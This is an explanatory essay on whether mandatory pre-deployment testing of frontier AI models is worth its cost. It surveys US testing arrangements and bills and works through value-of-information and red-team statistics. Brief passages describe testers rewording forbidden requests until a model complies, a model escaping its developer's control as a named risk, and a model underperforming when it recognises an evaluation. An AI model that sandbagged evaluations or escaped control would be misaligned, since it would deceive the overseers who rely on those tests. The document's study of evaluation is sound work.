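# The value of information from mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

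## What would a testing mandate require, and what testing happens already?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A single model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Its developer does not learn the full range of its abilities just by building it, so someone has to try it out. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, done by the developer or an outside evaluator before outside users get the model. A testing mandate is a legal duty to test a model in this way before release, whether or not the government has the power to stop the release.

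A testing mandate would take money, staff time and possibly weeks of delay to provide information about a model while there is still time to act on it. How worthwhile that is depends on what people would have found out anyway and what they would do differently once they knew. In the United States, a good deal of testing already happens without a federal law requiring it, so the fair comparison for a mandate is with that testing rather than with no testing.

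### What the tests look for, and who runs them

For cyberattacks, evaluators give the model a simulated network or a piece of vulnerable software and record how far it gets in breaking in. They cannot test biological and chemical weapons abilities by having someone make a real weapon, so they ask the model expert-written questions about the hard steps, or run trials that compare how well novices do a related task with and without the model's help. Tests of autonomous action give the model long tasks to do without human guidance, and check both whether it finishes them and whether it stays within the limits the testers set. Testers also attack the safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that are meant to keep users from dangerous abilities. For example, they may reword a forbidden request until the model complies.

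Testing a model's safeguards and testing its capabilities can produce opposite results. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to do it, and testers who can't get around the refusal won't see that ability. For this reason, developers frequently give government testers a version with reduced or removed safeguards, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's evaluator of frontier models, wrote when it announced its May 2026 agreements.

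The developer usually tests a model first. CAISI, its British counterpart the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and private evaluators such as the non-profit METR also test models from several developers. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman from New Jersey who sponsored the main federal mandate proposed so far, argues that private evaluators can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. His point about clearances has some force for tests that involve weapons, because some of the knowledge a tester would need is secret.

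### What a result can change

Someone who has a test result in hand can release the model as planned, release it with restrictions, hold it back and fix it, or abandon it. Restrictions can mean stronger filters, or fewer users. Anthropic took the second route in April 2026 with its model Mythos, which it offered to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattack before wider availability. Under voluntary testing the developer makes this choice. Under a mandate a government agency may make part of it. Either way, a result that would lead to the same choice whatever it turned out to be has no value for the decision, however interesting it is. (The arithmetic of this comes in the next section.)

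A test can clear a dangerous model (a false negative) or flag a model that is safe to release (a false positive). How often each error occurs depends partly on the test and partly on how common dangerous models are. The prior is the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous if released as planned.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that the test flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous. The test would catch 60 of them, miss 40, and raise false alarms for 495 of the 9,900 safe models. If releasing a dangerous model does $40 billion of harm, and holding and fixing a model costs $1 billion, then each miss costs 40 times as much as each needless hold, but there are 495 needless holds and only 40 misses.

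The example makes two important simplifications. The 1% can only be a judgement, not an observed frequency, because nobody has released 10,000 frontier models. Whether a model is dangerous also depends on how it is released. The same system may be dangerous on open release and fairly safe if only fifty vetted companies can use it, so the definition of the prior includes the words "if released as planned".

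### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government opened the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with it from 2024. In May 2026, while those two renegotiated theirs, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. The five do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as every major frontier developer in the country.

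By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may also include assessments after release and other research, which the agreements cover too, and CAISI did not give a breakdown. It also did not say how often a result led a developer to change anything, only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". The agreements give CAISI access to models but no power over their release. They allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

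The arrangement is also fragile. CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Its director, Chris Fall, took the job in April and resigned three months later, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which by then called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press report of 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP story in PBS News' *AP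 sources* (2026).

A legal duty to test would add more as voluntary testing weakens. But mandatory testing needs skilled people, and a government that lets its existing testers leave will have fewer of them.

The second part of the voluntary system is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to write a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* says the 30 days come before release, while MeriTalk says they come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which could be considerably earlier. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Trump had called off signing an earlier version because, he said, he did not want the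 government to slow innovation.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that its tests assess cyberattack capability. If so, the framework covers less than CAISI's own work, which also covers chemical and biological weapons.

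On 10 September the text was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. Other developers may have done the same without saying so. A developer can still act on a finding that nobody else sees, but secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to measure what would happen without a new rule, which is the baseline they need to work out what a mandate would add.

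On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies listed as attending that meeting include Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft, so they are not the same group as CAISI's partners.

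### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer thinks none of this is enough. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he conceded that responsible companies had cooperated with the government quickly and voluntarily in the Mythos episode, but objected that nobody can count on this always being the norm. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York.

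Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* lists autonomous action as a subject of the review.

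The NSA would have 30 days for the review, with one optional 30-day extension. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

That last provision protects developers from an agency that never reaches a decision. But it also means society could bear up to 60 days of delay and learn little or nothing, since a review can end unfinished and without a result. How often this would happen depends on how many models and modified versions arrive at once and how many evaluators the NSA can assign to them.

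Unlike the voluntary system, the bill would cover developers who now decline to take part, guarantee testers access to training records and deployment plans rather than only what a developer agrees to share, and attach a consequence to the result. It is hard to estimate how much new information would come from the reluctant developers. If nearly every capable developer already submits its models in good faith, the mandate would mostly repeat tests that would have happened anyway, and the gain would come from the consequence. If the developers who stay away are the careless ones, a handful of extra tests could be worth more than all the others.

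The House has referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Very little time remains, since the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety, though its scope and timing are uncertain with a Republican president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also finds it unclear what shape the effort will take.

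### Duties to test, to disclose and to submit to audit

Other federal proposals would give the power to stop a release to a different body, or omit it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, and the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The $40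 billion in the invented example is well above the damage threshold, but it would be harder to turn a worrying test result into evidence that satisfies a judge.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, takes another approach. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed outside body of whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. This is an audit, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model to find that a company has a sensible testing plan and follows it.

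The same distinction applies to laws already passed. The European Union's AI Act does require testing. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers may run these tests themselves and don't need an official's approval before release.

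California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. This leads to testing indirectly, because a company must carry out any testing its framework promises, but the company decides what the framework contains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar publishing and reporting duties. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Illinois's law is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits.

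Testing before release cannot replace incident reporting. Commenting on an earlier Senate bill, Daniel Ho of Stanford University called pre-deployment testing important but not enough, and urged lawmakers to pair it with reports of harm after release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Several federal proposals would displace state law, and a federal law that added a test but removed a state's incident reports would gain one kind of information and lose another. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep state laws where they protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but bill text has not followed.

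## How is the value of a test calculated?

The standard method for pricing information comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it at Harvard Business School in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), for problems such as what to do with a batch of machine parts that may contain defects. The manufacturer can send the batch straight to the assembly line, pay to inspect every part, or check a small sample before choosing between the two. The method gives the most the manufacturer should pay for that sample.

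A developer with a finished frontier model faces a similar choice, but with one model instead of thousands of parts. Little published work applies this calculation to testing mandates. The definitions here are Raiffa and Schlaifer's, the numbers for AI are invented, and the arithmetic that combines them does not come from any published study.

### Information pays by changing a decision

Raiffa and Schlaifer begin with the choice someone would make without any test. They then work out the best choice after each possible result. If a result leaves the original choice in place, its value is zero. If it leads to a different choice, its value is the expected gain from switching, given what the person now believes. The expected value of the test is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each result. Subtracting the cost of testing gives the net gain.

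Calculating the value of a test means working backwards from what the decision-maker would do after each possible result. So nobody can calculate the value of a testing mandate until its drafters have decided what happens when a test suggests that a model is dangerous.

The value of a test can be measured in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer mention the number of patients cured as another possible scale, as long as the cost of the test and the consequences of the decision are both measured on it. The calculation uses only the difference in value between releasing a frontier model and holding it, so no one needs to know the model's total worth to society.

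Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same theory to an AI agent that a company already uses to conduct job interviews. They prove that evaluating such an agent has no value if the firm can't repair it or has set its repair schedule in advance. Evaluation also has no value if repairs are free and the firm has the capacity to make all of them, since it would fix everything anyway. But if the firm can repair only one of two faults, the value of knowing which is worse equals the difference between them. These results come from the paper's mathematical model, and its interview data are not a test of them. Still, the conclusion that a budget for evaluation can't be judged separately from a budget for repair applies directly to a mandate. A government that paid for excellent testers would gain little if developers had no engineers free to fix what the testers found.

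### The invented case, step by step

The invented model from earlier has a 1% prior probability of being dangerous, and would do $40 billion of harm if it were dangerous and the developer released it. Releasing it untested therefore has an expected loss of 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million. Holding and fixing it costs $1 billion whether or not it is dangerous, so without a test, the better choice is to release it.

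Releasing and holding the model have the same expected value when the prior probability of danger is 2.5%, because 2.5% of $40 billion is $1 billion. Holding is the better choice only for someone who thinks the danger is more likely than that.

Now suppose a perfect test existed. In 99 cases out of 100 it would show the model to be safe, and the developer would release it as it would have done without the test. In the remaining case the developer would hold the model back and fix it, spending $1 billion to avoid $40 billion of harm. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.01 × ($40 billion − $1 billion) = $390 million. That is slightly less than the $400 million expected loss because the developer still has to pay for the fix. No real test of this model can be worth more, so no one should spend more than $390 million on testing it, including the cost of any delay.

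A real test makes mistakes. The invented one has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. To find out what its results mean, one needs Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. After an alarm, the rule gives:

probability that the model is dangerous = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

With the invented numbers, this is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.0495), or 10.8%. An alarm raises the probability almost elevenfold, but about nine in ten alarms are false. After a clean result, the same rule gives 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.9405), or 0.42%, so a clean result cuts the probability by a bit more than half.

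A shortcut uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. An alarm is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 times more probable from a dangerous model. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 99, so the odds after an alarm are 12 to 99, which is 10.8% again. For a clean result the ratio is 40 ÷ 95, or about 0.42. (That it nearly matches the 0.42% probability is a coincidence.)

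Each result now leads to a choice. At 10.8%, releasing has an expected loss of about $4.3 billion, so the developer should hold the model even though the alarm is probably false. At 0.42%, the expected loss is about $170 million and it should release. The alarm changes the decision and the clean result does not, which means that all of the test's value comes from alarms:

value of the test = prior × sensitivity × (harm − cost of holding) − (1 − prior) × false-positive rate × cost of holding

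Before the costs of testing and delay, the value of the test is 0.01 × 0.6 × $39 billion − 0.99 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $234 million − $49.5 million = $184.5 million. The test reduces the total expected loss from $400 million to $215.5 million, most of which comes from the dangerous models that the test misses.

So the real test is worth about 47% of a perfect one. The 60% sensitivity alone does not determine this figure. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, warns against two similar shortcuts with the example of an oil company that can buy a seismic survey for $2 million before drilling a well. The well's expected value is $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and perfect information about it would be worth $3.96 million if the company cared only about its average return. If the survey's correlation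 with the truth is 0.5, Bickel's formula gives it a value of only about $0.83 million, because it would rarely turn up anything bad enough to stop the drilling. The first shortcut is to conclude that the survey is worth buying because perfect information is worth more than the survey costs. The second is to treat a correlation of 0.5 as half of perfect information, which would value the survey at about $2 million.

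### When the test is worth nothing

An alarm has value only if it raises the probability of danger above the 2.5% break-even point. From a 1% prior, this requires a likelihood ratio above 99 ÷ 39, or about 2.5. If the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the sensitivity must be above about 12.7%. If the sensitivity stays at 60%, the false-positive rate must be below about 23.6%. With a weaker test, a sensible developer would release the model whatever the result.

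A test's value is never below zero to someone who is free to ignore the result, but it can be negative under a mandate that forces a developer to hold a model after every alarm. With the same invented numbers but a sensitivity of only 10%, such a mandate would lose $10.5 million per model even if testing were free, because the needless holds would cost more than the few justified ones would save.

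In the invented case, each extra percentage point of sensitivity adds $3.9 million to the test's value, and each extra point of false positives subtracts $9.9 million. If testers could raise the sensitivity to 80% by doubling the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, the test's value would rise to $213 million. There is nothing special about 5%. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians were as superstitious about the conventional figures of .05 and .95 as other people are about the number 13. They advised choosing error rates according to what the errors cost.

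The prior matters just as much as the quality of the test. Here are the values for the same invented harm, holding cost and error rates at six different priors:

| Prior | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Release | $78 million | $0 |
| 0.5% | Release | $195 million | $67 million |
| 1% | Release | $390 million | $184.5 million |
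| 2.5% | Either | $975 million | $536 million |
| 4% | Hold | $960 million | $288 million |
| 10% | Hold | $900 million | $0 |

Below a prior of about 0.21%, even an alarm leaves the danger under the break-even point, so the developer releases regardless. Above 2.5%, the default switches from releasing to holding, and the test's value then comes from clean results that let a safe model out. The formula changes accordingly:

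value of the test = (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate) × cost of holding − prior × (1 − sensitivity) × (harm − cost of holding)

At a prior of 4%, the test is worth $288 million. Above about 5.7%, a clean result is no longer reassuring enough to justify release, so the test is worthless again. At 10%, perfect information would be worth $900 million, but this test would be worth nothing. A regulator who was very worried about a model would need a better test or would have to hold the model back.

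The value peaks at 2.5%, where the person deciding is indifferent between the two options, because either result will then determine the choice. Bickel surveys several proofs that the value of information is highest at the point of indifference, each under its own restrictions on how the probabilities may vary. He also cites Gould's 1974 result that more uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable. In the table, too, someone who gives danger a 10% chance is less certain than someone who gives it 2.5%, but gets less from the test.

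The result depends heavily on the prior, which nobody can observe. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that the decision whether to run an experiment must depend critically on the prior, and that the decision maker has a duty to state one, however much they would like more evidence first. In some problems, enough data can lead people with very different priors to the same choice, but the decision whether to pay for the data has to be made before anyone has seen it. In the invented case, two regulators who agreed on everything except the prior, with one at 0.2% and the other at 2.5%, would disagree about the value of the mandate by more than half a billion dollars per model.

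The size of the harm matters in much the same way. With the prior back at 1%, the test has value only for harms between about $9.25 billion and $236 billion. Below that range, a model that triggers an alarm is still worth releasing. Above it, even a model with a clean result is too dangerous to release, which is one reason very large harms need separate treatment.

### What the calculation assumes

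The invented case assumes that holding and fixing a model removes all the harm. The $39 billion gain from each catch shrinks if the fix works only partly, or if another developer soon releases something equally dangerous. The test stops being worthwhile if holding the model prevents less than about 23% of the harm. The calculation also assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If developers or officials overrule half of the alarms at random, the test's value falls by half, to about $92 million.

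The example has only two options, but real developers have more. Suppose the developer could also release the model to a restricted group of users, at an invented cost of $200 million, and that this would prevent three quarters of the harm. Without a test, restricted release would now be the best choice, with an expected loss of $300 million instead of $400 million. The test would still lead to full release after a clean result and to a hold after an alarm, but its value would drop from $184.5 million to $84.5 million, because the developer would now lose less by deciding without it. With different numbers, an extra option can raise the test's value by giving the developer a better way to use the result. Bickel cites Hilton's 1981 proof that no general rule determines whether an extra option raises or lowers the value. Cheap precautions can prevent some of the same harm as testing, so an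 analysis that leaves them out may overstate what a test is worth.

The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $40 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $400 million. Many people would pay more than $400 million to avoid that risk. Their caution would probably lead them to hold back more models, but it wouldn't necessarily make them pay more for tests, since someone who would hold back a model without testing it gains nothing from an alarm.

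Two other assumptions concern the test itself. The first is that its error rates are known. The 60% and 5% used here are invented, and real figures would be very hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current methods do not reliably assess either what models can do or how they tend to behave. The second assumption is that users get the same model that the testers saw. Zhang and Esposito estimated that an evaluation of the job-interview agent was out of date after about five weeks, because by then uncertainty from changes the firm had not logged was as large as the biggest difference they saw from one of the firm's own updates. They call the figure imprecise, and an agent in daily use changes for reasons that do not apply to a model waiting for release. Still, a developer that kept training its model during a 30-day review could release a version that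 the test result no longer described.

### What a mandate adds to existing testing

Raiffa and Schlaifer measure the value of information against the choice that someone would make without it. The value of a mandate is therefore measured against the testing that developers already do, and it is the full $184.5 million only where a developer would otherwise have released the model without learning anything.

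If developers already ran the invented test on four out of five models and acted on the results, the mandate would add the test's full value only for the fifth model, an average of $36.9 million per model. Perhaps more realistically, developers might already run a weaker test. If that test had a sensitivity of 40% and the mandate raised it to 60% without adding false alarms, the gain would be 0.01 × 0.2 × $39 billion, or $78 million per model.

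A mandate might also add a government test to the developer's own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government's test has the same error rates as the developer's and that its mistakes are independent. For models that the developer's test flagged, the second test would be worthless, because even after a clean result the probability of danger would still be about 4.9%, and the developer should still hold the model back. For models that passed, the second test would catch some of the dangerous ones that the developer missed, but it would also raise more false alarms. Averaged across all models, it would be worth about $47 million per model, roughly a quarter of the first test's value.

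That is probably generous, because evaluators who use similar questions and similar methods of drawing out a model's abilities will tend to miss the same things. A repeat that missed exactly the same models would add nothing. A test that used a different method to detect the danger would be worth more, even if it was no more accurate overall. But after the developer's own test, perfect information would be worth only another $205.5 million, so no additional test could be worth more than that.

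### Why a developer would test too little

The $184.5 million is the value of testing to society. A developer compares the costs with what it would lose itself, so it might not test unless the law requires it.

Suppose that the developer bears the whole $1 billion cost of holding the model but only 10% of the harm from a dangerous release, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. A dangerous release would then cost it $4 billion, so holding the model would be in its financial interest only if the chance of danger were above 25%. The alarm in this invented example raises that chance to 10.8%, so the developer would still release the model and therefore has no reason to pay for the test. The alarm would change its decision only if the developer bore at least about 23% of the harm.

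A developer that bears half of the harm would act on the alarm, but it would value the test at only $64.5 million, compared with $184.5 million for society as a whole. If testing and delay cost $100 million, the developer would skip the test even though society would gain from it overall. The developer would also invest too little in improving the test, because each extra point of sensitivity would be worth $1.9 million to it and $3.9 million to society as a whole.

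In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies that deploy AI do too little verification whenever they bear less than the full social cost of failures, and the shortfall grows as liability gets weaker. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers attackers who take over AI agents with access to a firm's systems. The damage can spread to customers, partners and critical infrastructure, and because the firm doesn't pay for all of it, the firm may deploy more AI than is good for society. Both arguments apply even if the firm is careful and honest. How far a real frontier developer's incentives differ from society's interests depends on the courts, the developer's insurance and how much its customers would punish it.

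Stricter liability could close some of the gap without a testing mandate, by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses this as the judgment-proof problem and finds strong evidence for it in studies of environmental damage. In the invented case, a developer with $5 billion of assets would ignore the alarm even if the law held it liable for all $40 billion, because it could lose only $5 billion and the alarm would change its decision only if it had at least $9.25 billion at stake. Compulsory insurance may help, since an insurer that charges premiums according to risk makes the developer pay for expected harm in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against losses that would fall on other people.

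Developers may also be too cautious. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that restricting access to a model can be profitable, because it protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the company, while other people lose uses of the model such as defending themselves against attacks. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a company gains from releasing a model openly and outsiders are harmed by its misuse. The externality argument therefore needs more care than it usually gets, because holding a model back also harms outsiders.

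In the invented case, the developer's decision depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the holding cost. If it bears 10% of each, its break-even point is 2.5%, the same as society's, and it will act on the right results. If it bears half of the harm but only 10% of the holding cost, it will hold any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is too cautious. Even a developer that bears 10% of each would buy too little testing, because the test would be worth only $18.45 million to it and it would have to pay the full price.

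A mandate can correct this underinvestment by requiring the test, but if the developer would ignore an alarm, the law also has to change what happens after one. If the law required only the test, the developer in the earlier example, which bears a tenth of the harm and all of the holding cost, would pay for the test, see the alarm and release the model anyway. The result would be worth nothing unless someone else could use it, for example to prepare for an attack. If the law instead gave the release decision to an agency that counted the full $40 billion, the same test would be worth $184.5 million before costs. All of that would be a gain over the baseline, because without the law this developer would have released the model even after an alarm from this test.

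## How much does a clean result prove?

The invented test in the last section had known error rates, so we could calculate that a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 1% to 0.42%. Evaluators of real models usually don't know these rates. They may know only that a model refused all 520 dangerous requests on a list. To work out how much that result lowers the probability of danger, they need to know how often a dangerous model would also refuse them all.

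### The rule of three

If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. After a clean result, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. If the rate were any higher, the test would find at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time.

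When an event never occurs in a series of trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this shortcut in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, as long as the reports covered more than 30 patients.

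With a bound of 0.57%, a model that answers a million prompts a day could give 5,700 harmful answers a day without contradicting the clean test. But the bound doesn't make 5,700 likely, and calculating an expected loss requires the average rate rather than a pessimistic one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in decision calculations, and recommends stating an honest prior and using the whole resulting distribution. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would have an average estimate of 0.19% after 520 clean prompts, a third of the bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting point, gives 0.10%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, so the problem gets worse when an agency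 adds up several kinds of harm.

### From a clean list to a release decision

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these statistics to AI models. It is a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but the mathematics is elementary and recalculating the figures below gives the same answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Evaluators would need 2,995 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%, but the longest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

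A regulator also needs to know how often an acceptable model would pass. Kaur compares a model that has harm rate p with one that has half that rate, which gives a clean result this likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who started with even odds between the two models would still see a 44% chance that the tested model is the worse one. At a harm rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance is 7%. A clean result on these prompts is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

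The evidence needed to justify release depends on the costs and the prior. Under Kaur's rule, a clean result justifies release if its likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ (cost ratio × prior odds), where the cost ratio is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless delay. With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. The last column of the table applies the rule to a prior of 1%.

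| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Prompts needed, even prior odds | Prompts needed, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 9,204 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 92,097 | 201 |

The very large numbers come from the even odds as much as from the rarity of the harm. With a cost ratio of 100, a 1% prior is already almost low enough to justify release, so a clean result needs to provide only a little evidence. In the invented case, where a missed danger costs $39 billion more than a hold and a needless hold costs $1 billion, the rule requires no evidence before release. This agrees with the earlier finding that only an alarm would change the decision.

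Longer lists can fail acceptable models. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.05% has only a 1% chance of getting through 9,204 prompts without a harmful answer, so requiring a clean result on a list that long would fail 99% of such models. The regulator would have to allow a few harmful answers or define an acceptable model as one that never gives any. Under the second definition, 4,603 prompts would be enough at a harm rate of 0.1%, and every acceptable model would pass.

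This choice of definition has a large effect on what the test is worth. In the invented case, suppose a dangerous model gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts. If safe models never give any, a list of 520 prompts has a sensitivity of 40.6% and no false positives, and is worth $158 million before costs. But if safe models also give one per 2,000 prompts, in ways that do no real damage, a single harmful answer is too weak a reason to hold the model. The developer would do better to hold it only after at least two, and the list would then be worth about $9 million.

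### What makes a test stronger

A test that sharply separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a team of experts elicits the dangerous behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and reports a success with 10% of acceptable ones. If the team reports no success with a model, the likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11. A list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any published procedure.

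A team's success rate on dangerous models doesn't show by itself how much a failed attack proves. The gap between that rate and the team's success rate on acceptable models matters more. If the team succeeded with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five separate failures would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure by the more discriminating team.

Evaluators also need to count trials carefully. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last answer, has run one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Fixed lists have a milder form of this problem because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per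 family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that the correction is only an approximation.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported problems with four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the answers to one of those four prompts were bad. Readers can't tell what share of all the answers was harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

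To measure the 90% in the experts' example, evaluators need a positive control, which means running the test on a model known to have the capability. If the test often misses the capability there, not finding it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. A positive control can still overstate how well the test detects the capability in a new model if that model, unlike the reference model, underperforms when it recognises an evaluation. Evaluators also need to run the test on an acceptable model to find out how often the test raises a false alarm.

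A clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper bound on the harm rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are linked. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the lists' prompts clustered in a narrow region, apart from the users' prompts. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the lists are meant to resemble attacks rather than ordinary use, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

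### Whether a model can do something, and how often it does

The rule of three is about how often a model does something, but one confirmed success is enough to show that the model can do it at all. If a model breaks into a test network and the evaluators check that the break-in was real, earlier failures no longer matter. In Kaur's terms, a reproduced success from a procedure with a 1% chance of a false success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. A clean result on a list of prompts barely changes those odds, because a model that shows the ability only rarely would probably have passed too.

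When the question is how often a model gives harmful answers, a single harmful answer may be evidence that the model is safer. Among 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers and a model with half that rate about three, so seeing only one favours the safer model by a factor of almost seven. Kaur is right that a clean result at this rate is stronger evidence than a single observed harm, but both results favour the safer model.

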